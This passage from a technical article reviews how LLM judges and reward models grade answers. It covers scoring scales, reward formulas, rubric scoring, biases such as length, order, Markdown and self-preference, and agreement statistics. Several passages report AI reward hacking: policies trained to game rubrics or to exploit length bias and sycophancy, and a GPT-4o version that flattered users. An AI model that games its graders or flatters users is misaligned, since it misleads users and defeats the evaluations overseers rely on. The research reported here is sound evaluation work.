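| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement between the judges and people was highest overall on the 0-to-5 scale, but only slightly higher than on 0 to 100, and there were exceptions. Agreement was highest on 0 to 100 for sentence similarity, and on 0 to 10 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. Mistral 7B, the weakest judge, agreed with people most on 0 to 100. The students also changed scales and agreed least with one another on 0 to 10, which may partly explain why the judges' agreement with them was low on that scale. The type of task affected agreement far more than the scale did. On 0 to 5, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for MT-Bench.

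A stronger reason not to convert marks between scales is that, for open-ended answers, changing the scale changes the judgments as well as the units. In a larger test in the study, with LLMs alone, each model marked the same items on all three scales. The average agreement between a model's marks on different scales was 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for MT-Bench, which has open-ended answers. Results for such answers are therefore not directly comparable across scales.

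### Fine-tuning a judge on verdicts

A developer can train a model on examples of the verdicts it should give, rather than relying on a prompt alone. Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, mark answers from 0 to 9. They then trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to produce the same marks on about 164,000 examples. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 42 to 88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

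The objective here is to reproduce the labeler's marks, including its consistent errors. The agreement of 88 cannot reveal those errors because the test counts the labeler's marks as correct.

Fine-tuning can produce a small, cheap judge. *Verdict* cites fine-tuned judges of 7 billion parameters that match leading commercial models, but warns that such judges can fit their training data too closely. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested this by giving judges new answers to two sets of questions, one used in training and one held out. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on the held-out questions. Developers who report a judge's accuracy should therefore say whether the judge was trained on the test questions.

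### Training a judge to reason first

A reasoning judge writes an analysis, often hundreds of words long, before it gives its mark. Liu and colleagues trained theirs in two stages. In the first, the smaller model learned to imitate both the reasoning and the marks of gpt-oss-120b. In the second, reinforcement learning, it wrote its own analyses and received a reward that depended on its mark ŝ and the labeler's mark s:

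reward = (81 − (ŝ − s)²) / 81

The number 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. A mark that breaks the required format earns −1. If the labeler gave a 7, the rewards are:

| Judge's mark | Squared error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 49 | 0.40 |
| Not a whole number from 0 to 9 | – | −1.00 |

The difference between an exact mark and a near miss looks tiny, but the algorithm magnifies it. The model writes eight analyses for each example, and the algorithm takes each analysis's reward, subtracts the average of the eight, and divides by their standard deviation. Small differences therefore still determine which analyses become more probable when all eight marks are close.

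Squared error also favors hedging. Suppose the labeler is equally likely to give a 2 or an 8, and the judge cannot tell which. A mark of 5 has an expected squared error of 9, while a 2 or an 8 has one of 18. The judge therefore does best by giving a 5, even though the labeler would never give that mark, so a middling mark can mean either a middling answer or an uncertain judge.

The reward used to train an LLM judge depends only on its verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that pairwise judges usually get a reward of 1 for picking the labeled winner and 0 otherwise. This doesn't directly supervise how the judge chooses and weighs criteria in its analysis, so a correct verdict reached for a bad reason gets full reward. The written analysis can help an evaluator find mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the judge reached its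 verdict for the reasons it gave.

The second stage, reinforcement learning, mostly fixed the format. Liu and colleagues found that 5–10% of replies were malformed after imitation alone, and less than 1% after reinforcement learning. The length of the analyses made a clearer difference. Judges with 8 billion parameters reached agreement scores of 80, 86 and 89 when their analyses averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. The judge with the shortest analyses also had about a quarter fewer training examples, which may explain part of its lower score.

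These results seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that explanations often hurt. One difference is that Wang's team asked ordinary chat models for a brief explanation, whereas the Qwen3 models had already learned to reason at length before they were trained as judges. Without that further training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 85.0% of comparisons when it reasoned and 79.8% when it did not. But gpt-oss-120b, the labeler, also reasons, so some of this advantage may come from the similarity between the two models. After fine-tuning, judges with and without reasoning differed much less in how often they agreed with the labeler, but training policies on their scores had very different effects.

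### Checking answers against a rubric

A rubric grader is usually a general model with a prompt, so assistant training still shapes its verdicts, but the rubric's author decides which criteria it checks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instruct the judge to report "whether the criteria is met, and not whether the response is good". This matters for criteria that describe faults. If the criterion is "is overly verbose", the correct verdict on a concise answer is "not met", and a negative weight turns that into credit. Write w for a criterion's weight, and let g be 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is

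score = (Σ w·g over positive weights + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights) / Σ |w|

Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and an answer advises cooling it under running water, covering it with a clean dressing and rubbing butter on the burn.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Says to cover it with a clean dressing | 3 | Yes | 3 |
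| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends butter | −4 | Yes | 0 |

The answer earns 8 of 14 points, or 0.57. Without the butter recommendation, it would earn 12, or 0.86. A blank answer would earn 4, or 0.29, because it doesn't recommend butter.

Other formulas give different results, so a rubric score of 0.6 means little without the formula. Zhang and colleagues divide by the sum of the positive weights only, which gives (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.40 for the answer with butter and zero for a blank one. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, divides by the sum of all the weights, which for this rubric would give 4/6 = 0.67 with butter and 8/6 = 1.33 without.

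Some evaluators instead pass an answer only if it passes every check, so the judge's mistakes add up. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% of good answers pass. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the choice of checks. The judges graded security reports on simulated cloud systems with planted flaws, so the researchers knew which reports were correct. Six hand-written checks passed 96% of the correct reports. Twelve checks written by a model passed 4%, mostly because they required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice to disable anonymous access. Both rubrics rejected every flawed report.

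Swapping one Claude model for another changed these rates by only a few points, though judges from other companies might differ more. The choice of model mattered far more when the criteria were vague. With a general 1-to-5 scale and a pass mark of 5, the share of correct reports that passed ranged from 12.5% to 79.2% across the three judges. With no criteria, every judge passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, with no instruction to check whether a report was complete, also passed every report that missed a planted flaw.

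Evaluators can grade the criteria together or separately. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, asks for all the verdicts in one reply to save computation. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric grading, recommends a separate request for each criterion, so that a good impression on one does not raise the verdict on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows this advice in its main experiments. The effect may be modest. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical answers with separate requests, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

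Asking the judge for a single overall verdict can matter much more. Asgari and colleagues also graded answers that human annotators had checked for faithfulness to a source text. When an answer had to pass ten separate checks, 41% of the faithful answers passed. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, 75% passed, because one borderline inference no longer failed an otherwise faithful answer.

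A rubric score measures whether an answer contains certain things more directly than whether the answer is good. If the burn answer dropped the butter and added when to see a doctor, but falsely claimed that every burn needs antibiotics, it would score a perfect 1.0, because no criterion mentions antibiotics. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from medical and science rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required checking whether a claim was true or whether something unwanted was absent.

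The same models can therefore give opposite verdicts with and without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had three leading models compare two versions of a medical model with and without a rubric, and the majority preference was the same both ways on only 28% of prompts. This is an extreme case, because the researchers had trained one version to score well on such rubrics.

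## Finding the biases a grader has inherited

A grader is biased when some feature of an answer changes the grader's verdict more than its effect on quality justifies. Length is a familiar example. A complete answer often needs more words than a partial one, so counting how often a grader picks the longer answer can't show whether it is biased or judging well. A test has to hold quality constant while varying the suspected feature, or measure quality some other way.

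Which features to test depends on how the grader was built:

| Where the bias enters | Typical bias | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels | Longer, more confident or more agreeable answers score higher | Write two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature |
| The base model | Some values or topics score higher | Train graders from different base models on the same preference pairs and compare them |
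| The way a judge compares answers | The answer in one position wins more often | Show every pair in both orders |
| The judge's own writing | Its own or related models' answers win more often | Replace its answer with an equally good one from another model |

Most LLM judges have had preference training, so their biases can come from raters' tastes as well as from their own habits.

### Tastes learned from raters

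Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) traced it partly to preference labels. Raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. Both raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. A model trained on such a reward model's scores can learn to flatter, as a version of GPT-4o did before OpenAI withdrew it in 2025.

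Graders can also exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj et al., 2025) compared preference models with people on pairs of answers that differed in length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. The models favored these features more than people did. Comparing a grader with people on the same pairs is therefore more informative than testing the grader alone.

Some developers, aware of length bias, have overcorrected for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong solution averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. A grader that scores only correctness should pick the correct solution over the wrong one equally often at either length. The oldest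 model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the shorter correct solutions but usually picked the long ones. Several newer models were instead more likely to score the wrong solution higher when the correct one was long. A small language model wrote the long versions, which may have made some of them worse, but they should still have beaten a wrong answer.

All five models also penalized doubt. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. Hedging a correct answer may reasonably cost it something, so they set out the order that a capable grader should follow:

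correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

Every model tended to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A high score from these models is therefore poor evidence that an answer's confidence is justified.

The researchers could remove some of these biases without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal representations of long answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction p that roughly stands for length. For a new answer with representation h, they removed the part that lies along p before computing the score:

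h′ = h − (p · h) p

The method reduced the length, hedging and order biases without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work on sycophancy or on a preference for the writing styles of particular language models, probably because neither corresponds to a single direction. Whether an answer is sycophantic, for example, depends on what the user believes and whether the user is right.

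### Leanings of the base model

A reward model also keeps some of its base model's leanings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models, each built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. They used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model is given a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and scores every token in its vocabulary as the reply, producing a complete ranking of one-token answers. Earlier work had applied this method to two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one favored variations of "Freedom".

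To find out whether this was a pattern, the team used word lists that psychologists had validated. Agency words concern individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The team asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, so the models' scores for these words depended on the question.

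The differences were of medium size, with a Cohen's d (the gap between averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, while Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33, so both groups had more communion words and the difference was one of degree. On a second word list, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. That evidence is weaker, because the pattern for authority, loyalty and sanctity was the same whether the question was about the best thing or the worst thing.

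The same split appeared in the language models underneath. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to agency and communion nouns, and found it both in the chat versions and in the pretrained versions that came before any instruction training. They also ranked the whole shared vocabulary by a score that compares a word's probability under Gemma, p, with its probability under Llama, q:

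score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.4 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is 0.25 × log 0.25, or about −0.35. The first factor keeps out noise from rare words. A word whose probability goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a far larger ratio, but its score is almost zero because both models are so unlikely to write it. "Freedom" ranked first, and "Love" ranked last apart from a formatting symbol. Across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models of different sizes, "Freedom" always scored above "Love", and the gap tended to grow with model size.

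Published reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models, so the team also trained its own from the same two small chat models, using identical data and settings. On a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, and never closed.

The team also trained on subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection and found that more data helped, though it appeared to take about 100,000 pairs or more to counter the difference between Llama and Gemma. The same amount did not close the gap between either of these and reward models based on Qwen, which leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's. Another group's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 pairs, still showed a large gap between Llama and Gemma versions, although that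 group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text and so may preserve its leanings too.

The study used one-word answers, which are unusual to grade, and it doesn't show how often the inherited leaning would change which of two full answers wins. An evaluator can check this by scoring the same answers with two reward models that share training data but have different base models, as some in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series do. If the two disagree mainly on questions about values or life choices, the base model is a likely cause, and either model's score is weak evidence of what raters would prefer on those questions.

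### The order of the answers

The simplest test for order effects is to show a judge two copies of the same answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges this way, also allowing them to declare a tie, and the shares of verdicts for the first and second copy differed by at most 0.04. But a tie is an easy verdict when the answers are identical. Norman and colleagues found that order strongly swayed one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the answers differed.

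Some judges favor the first answer they see, and others favor the second. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated this bias for 15 judges that had to pick a winner. By their estimates, DeepSeek-chat would choose the first of two equally good answers about 8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 80%. Sonnet still identified the five best answers in every set of 30 it judged. The researchers had shown it every pair in both orders, so each answer gained from the bias as often as it lost.

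### Preference for a judge's own answers

If a judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference. On tasks with an answer key, a researcher can check for the harmful kind by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right.

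That still isn't enough. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the solution. If it guesses, its own wrong answer wins half the time, and the test reports a strong bias where there is none. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer to the same question from another model, and measured how much more often the judge voted for its own:

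self-preference = P(votes for its own wrong answer) − P(votes for another model's wrong answer)

They applied the control to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets, and about half of the self-preference results were no longer statistically significant. In a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it voted for other models' wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often, so the 33.5% figure is not evidence of self-preference. Some self-preference remained on open-ended questions, where a panel of other LLMs decided which answer was worse. Qwen 2.5 32B voted for its own inferior answers 22.3% of the time, 11.9 points more than for comparable answers from other models. The excess was 4.9 points for the 7B version and slightly negative for the 3B version, so the more capable judges were not fairer here.

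Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked every answer out of 10. The researchers treated answers as equally good if their average marks were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted only the cases where it picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, they measured how often it picked a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

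LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine disfavored them, and three showed no significant preference. LongCat was also the best at picking the better answer when the quality gap was large, with 87 right out of 100. At the other end, DeepSeek-R1 got only 55 of these easy cases right, so its apparent bias against its own answers is little evidence of a real preference.

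These figures depend on which answers count as equally good. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample of answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method's on 79.8% of pairs. A judge that rates bullet points highly, and uses more of them than other models do, will also favor its own answers without recognizing them, and a baseline built from comparisons between other models' answers can't correct for that. To someone comparing systems, the cause matters less than the fact that the judge's own model wins comparisons it shouldn't.

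Asking judges to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking a majority vote, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Asking them to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

It is safer to use a judge unrelated to any system being compared, but the relationship may be hard to see. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes "preference leakage", in which a model learns from text written by the judge or a related model, and the judge then favors the model's outputs because they resemble its own. Few developers disclose enough about their training data to rule this out. Repeating the comparison with judges from several companies would at least show whether the ranking depends on using judges from one model family.

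### Formatting and length in LLM judges

Soumik's study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, compared nine ways of running a judge, including the plain prompt. To measure formatting bias, it used pairs with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. For length bias, it paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added no facts. Each preference score below is the share of verdicts for the Markdown or longer version minus the share for the other version. The last two columns give agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, where ties were allowed.

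| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer version | Agreement, plain prompt | Agreement, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

Formatting had the largest effect for most judges. Some preference for Markdown might be deserved, because it can make an answer easier to read. But two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of them. Two annotators are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap is wide for the most biased judges.

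The judges differed in whether they favored longer or shorter answers. With only 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance, but Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences for padded answers are too large to be. All five judges correctly chose a complete answer over one cut to about 40% of its length at least 88% of the time.

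Norman and colleagues' audit of 21 judges, including these five, found almost no length effect. They correlated the difference in length with the verdict across existing MT-Bench pairs, and every correlation was below 0.011. The two results are compatible because real answers differ in quality as well as length. Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the longer answer is clearly better in 30, the shorter is clearly better in 45, and the two are equally good in 25. A judge that gets every clear case right and picks the longer answer in 20 of the equal pairs will choose the longer answer 50 times out of 100. Its overall results show no preference for length, although it strongly prefers the longer answer when the two are equally good. Two competing systems of similar quality produce many such pairs, so someone comparing them needs the controlled test.

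In the combined method, the judge scores two answers on five criteria and reasons step by step, once with the answers in each order. If the two verdicts conflict, the result is a tie. This method raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised it by 7.3 points for Claude. All three gains remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons tested. Agreement barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

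However, agreement could improve without bias falling. Under the combined method, Claude's preference for Markdown was 0.73, slightly higher than before. Reasoning alone reduced it to 0.49, and no method reliably reduced the preference for length. An evaluator who adopts one of these methods should measure the bias again, since something other than reduced bias may have raised agreement.

### When a correction removes real quality

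Many evaluators correct for length statistically instead of changing the prompt. They add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model, estimate it from the judge's comparisons and subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that the comparisons cannot supply this estimate. Write q for an answer's quality, x for its length (1 if long, 0 if short) and c for the strength of the judge's length bias. Leaving order aside, the model is

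P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B + c(x_A − x_B)))

Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time. In log-odds, this means that the long answer's advantage in quality and the judge's bias toward length, c, add up to about 1. The long answer could be better by 1 with no bias, equally good with a bias of 1, or worse by 1 with a bias of 2. With any number of answers, adding some amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from c leaves the predictions unchanged. More comparisons therefore make the 73% more precise but don't help distinguish between the explanations. In tests with real judges, Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold and gained no information about c.

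Software still returns a number because it has a built-in assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on answers for which this assumption was true. They wrote sets of 30 answers in which extra words added no content, then measured what share of the five best answers each judge's ranking found. The correction raised that share from 50% to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 20 to 27 points for four other inexpensive judges. Most of the leading models had little or no length bias and gained nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5, which slightly preferred short answers, fell from 93% to 87%.

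The correction made grading worse where better answers really were longer. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human marks, it lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers, the share fell from 58% to 52%. The Nectar result is weaker evidence because GPT-4 produced the reference ranking and may have favored detail. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

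An evaluator can separate length bias from quality by writing the same content in a short and a long version and having the judge compare them. Soumik's padded answers use this method. If the extra words make the answer neither better nor worse, the judge's preference reflects only length bias and order effects. Having people check some of the pairs would help test that assumption.

Another option is to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this rule never applied a harmful correction when it had ten or more trusted verdicts. But even with 40, it applied a useful correction only 59% of the time.

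Biases also overlap, so correcting them one at a time is risky. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias in a reward model redirects training pressure towards others. It cites work in which a policy trained to exploit either length bias or sycophancy became worse on both. A developer who corrects for length should therefore test again for sycophancy and false confidence.

### When ties hide real differences

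Telling a judge to ignore a feature can make it ignore quality too. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied citations and source labels, which can make an answer look better supported than it is. Given a plain prompt and two answers with the same substance, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The researchers then wrote increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations, and the bias disappeared.

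They also tested judges on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right result, but the plain answer gave complete reasoning and the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step. Two annotators independently agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 pairs. Under the second-strictest prompt, which told judges to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and almost all their other verdicts were ties. Under the strictest prompt, a stress test that practically required ties, both fell to 15% or less and GPT-5.5 to 2%. The correctness-first prompt is closer to what an evaluator might write, but since both answers were correct, a judge following it had some reason to call them equal.

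The usual checks would miss this loss. The judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time when one answer was plainly wrong, and ties were the right verdict for answers that differed only in their citations. Ties were also reasonable on another 100 pairs where the annotators saw little or no difference. Zhao and colleagues call these ties calibrated, and call ties "resolution-destroying" when people see a clear gap between the answers. The tie rate alone doesn't show which kind a judge is producing, so a test set needs some pairs with a moderate difference that people have confirmed.

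An evaluation becomes much less sensitive when the judge declares ties on prompts where one system is better. Suppose one system is better on 60 prompts out of 100 and its rival on the other 40. If the judge turns 80% of these differences into ties, the result is 12 wins to 8, and the evaluator would need about five times as many prompts to detect the same advantage.

Showing a judge the answers in both orders can also lower its accuracy if every pair on which its two verdicts conflict is scored as a tie. Soumik tried this on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Agreement with the correct verdicts fell for all five judges, from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o. An evaluator can instead count a conflict as half a win for each answer, which still cancels the order effect in the average, or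 send the pair to a person.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost verdicts by having the judge work in two steps. The judge first rewrote each answer as a neutral record without citations, noting the final result, how complete the reasoning was and any missing support. It then compared the two records. On the 100 pairs with a moderate gap, each of five judges chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time. However, the judge does part of the grading in the first step, when it notes missing support. The procedure also used about four times as many tokens as a single verdict.

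## Measuring agreement with human raters

Bias tests show what influences an automated grader's scores, but not how often those scores are right. For open-ended tasks, the best available standard is usually the judgment of qualified people, so evaluators have people grade a sample of the outputs and measure how often the automated grades match theirs. The result depends on who those people are, how much they agree with one another, and which statistic the evaluator reports.

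### Running the comparison

The sample should resemble the outputs that the grader will score in use, because a grader's error rates depend on which system wrote the outputs. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models set up risk-prediction problems, re-tested its judge after adding five newer models. Before seeing the judge's verdicts, the researchers picked one response for every combination of model, subject area and prompt, for a total of 105. They also picked 45 unusual or hard cases and reported these separately, because including them would have misrepresented the judge's performance on ordinary responses. When they replaced one model with its successor, they also checked 21 of the successor's responses. The researchers supplied the human labels themselves, which is a weakness.

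Human raters should be independent and should not see the grader's verdicts. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded responses to 159 items without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. Seeing a verdict can change a rater's mind. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasoning, and in 34% of cases the raters were willing to switch. Raters should also answer the same question as the grader. *Tiny Moves* (2026), a project on refining hypotheses, gave its human raters the judge's exact prompt.

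The evaluator then measures how well the people agree with one another and compares the grader's figure with theirs. In the clinical study, the researchers compared each physician with the shared verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decided when those two disagreed. They accepted the grader if its score reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is risky because a smaller sample gives a wider interval, which makes it easier for a poor grader to pass.

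Another approach is to replace one human rater with the judge and see whether the panel becomes less consistent. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which describes a system that writes survey articles, used this approach with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for panels. Kappa was 0.658 for the all-human panel and 0.640 for panels with one expert replaced by the judge.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

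Suppose a person and a judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Person fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which they give the same verdict, here (75 + 10) / 100 = 85%. That sounds good, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed with this person 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

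κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the chance agreement, or how often the two would agree if each kept the same pass rate but gave verdicts independently. Both would pass an answer 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time, so p_e is 0.71. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48, which means their agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. If each had passed 50 of the answers and they had still agreed on 85, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70.

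*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an extreme example in which one of two labels makes up 95% of both raters' verdicts. Chance alone would then produce 90.5% agreement, so raw agreement of 90% is slightly below that.

Kappa needs a larger sample than raw agreement to reach the same precision. With 100 answers, the 85% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Kappa's margin is roughly 0.24, because the formula divides that error by 0.29, so the judge's true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.72.

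A judge can also agree well with human raters overall but poorly on a particular criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took the majority vote of three LLMs on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote's kappa with the human consensus was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. Someone who cares most about one criterion should therefore look at the kappa for that criterion.

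### When to use another statistic

Krippendorff's alpha suits panels of more than two raters, data with missing labels, and marks on an ordered scale. Its formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. The evaluator chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, every mismatch counts as 1. For numerical marks, the evaluator can use the squared difference, so that a 4 against a 5 counts much less than a 1 against a 5. If the average squared difference is 0.5 between marks for the same answer and 2 between randomly paired marks, alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

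Alpha can give partial credit for near misses, which matters on five-point scales, where raters often differ by one point. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language and translation skills, pairs of human raters gave the same mark 51% of the time but came within one point 79% of the time. Their alpha was 0.69. Weighted kappa gives similar partial credit when there are only two raters.

A correlation shows whether the judge ranks outputs in the same order as people do, but not whether the judge is consistently stricter or more lenient. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore also reports the average gap between human and judge marks, and kappa for the pass mark.

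Medical benchmarks often report macro F1, which gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. For each label c, with the person's verdicts taken as correct,

F1_c = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the cases where both gave that label, FP those where only the judge did, and FN those where only the person did. In the table above, F1 is 150/165 = 0.91 for passes and 20/35 = 0.57 for fails, and the macro F1 is their average, 0.74. The low F1 for fails shows that the judge is poor at finding bad answers, which is not apparent from the 85% raw agreement.

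### The 2023 claim that GPT-4 matched human agreement

MT-Bench helped popularize LLM judges. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and role-play. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with a person's vote 85% of the time, whereas two people agreed 81% of the time. The researchers concluded that strong LLM judges could agree with people as often as people agree with each other.

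Those figures leave out ties. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, and counted verdicts as ties if they changed with the order of the answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on the opening questions and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. On the follow-up questions, the figures were 66% and 67%. The 85% for opening questions covers 859 of 1,343 comparisons, less than two-thirds. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, so the claim holds for this group of raters. But people often disagreed, so matching their level of agreement is less demanding than the 85% suggests.

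Agreement also rose with the gap between the models' win rates, from about 70% for models with similar rates to nearly 100% for models that were far apart. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant, to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. An evaluator comparing two similar systems should expect agreement closer to 70%.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

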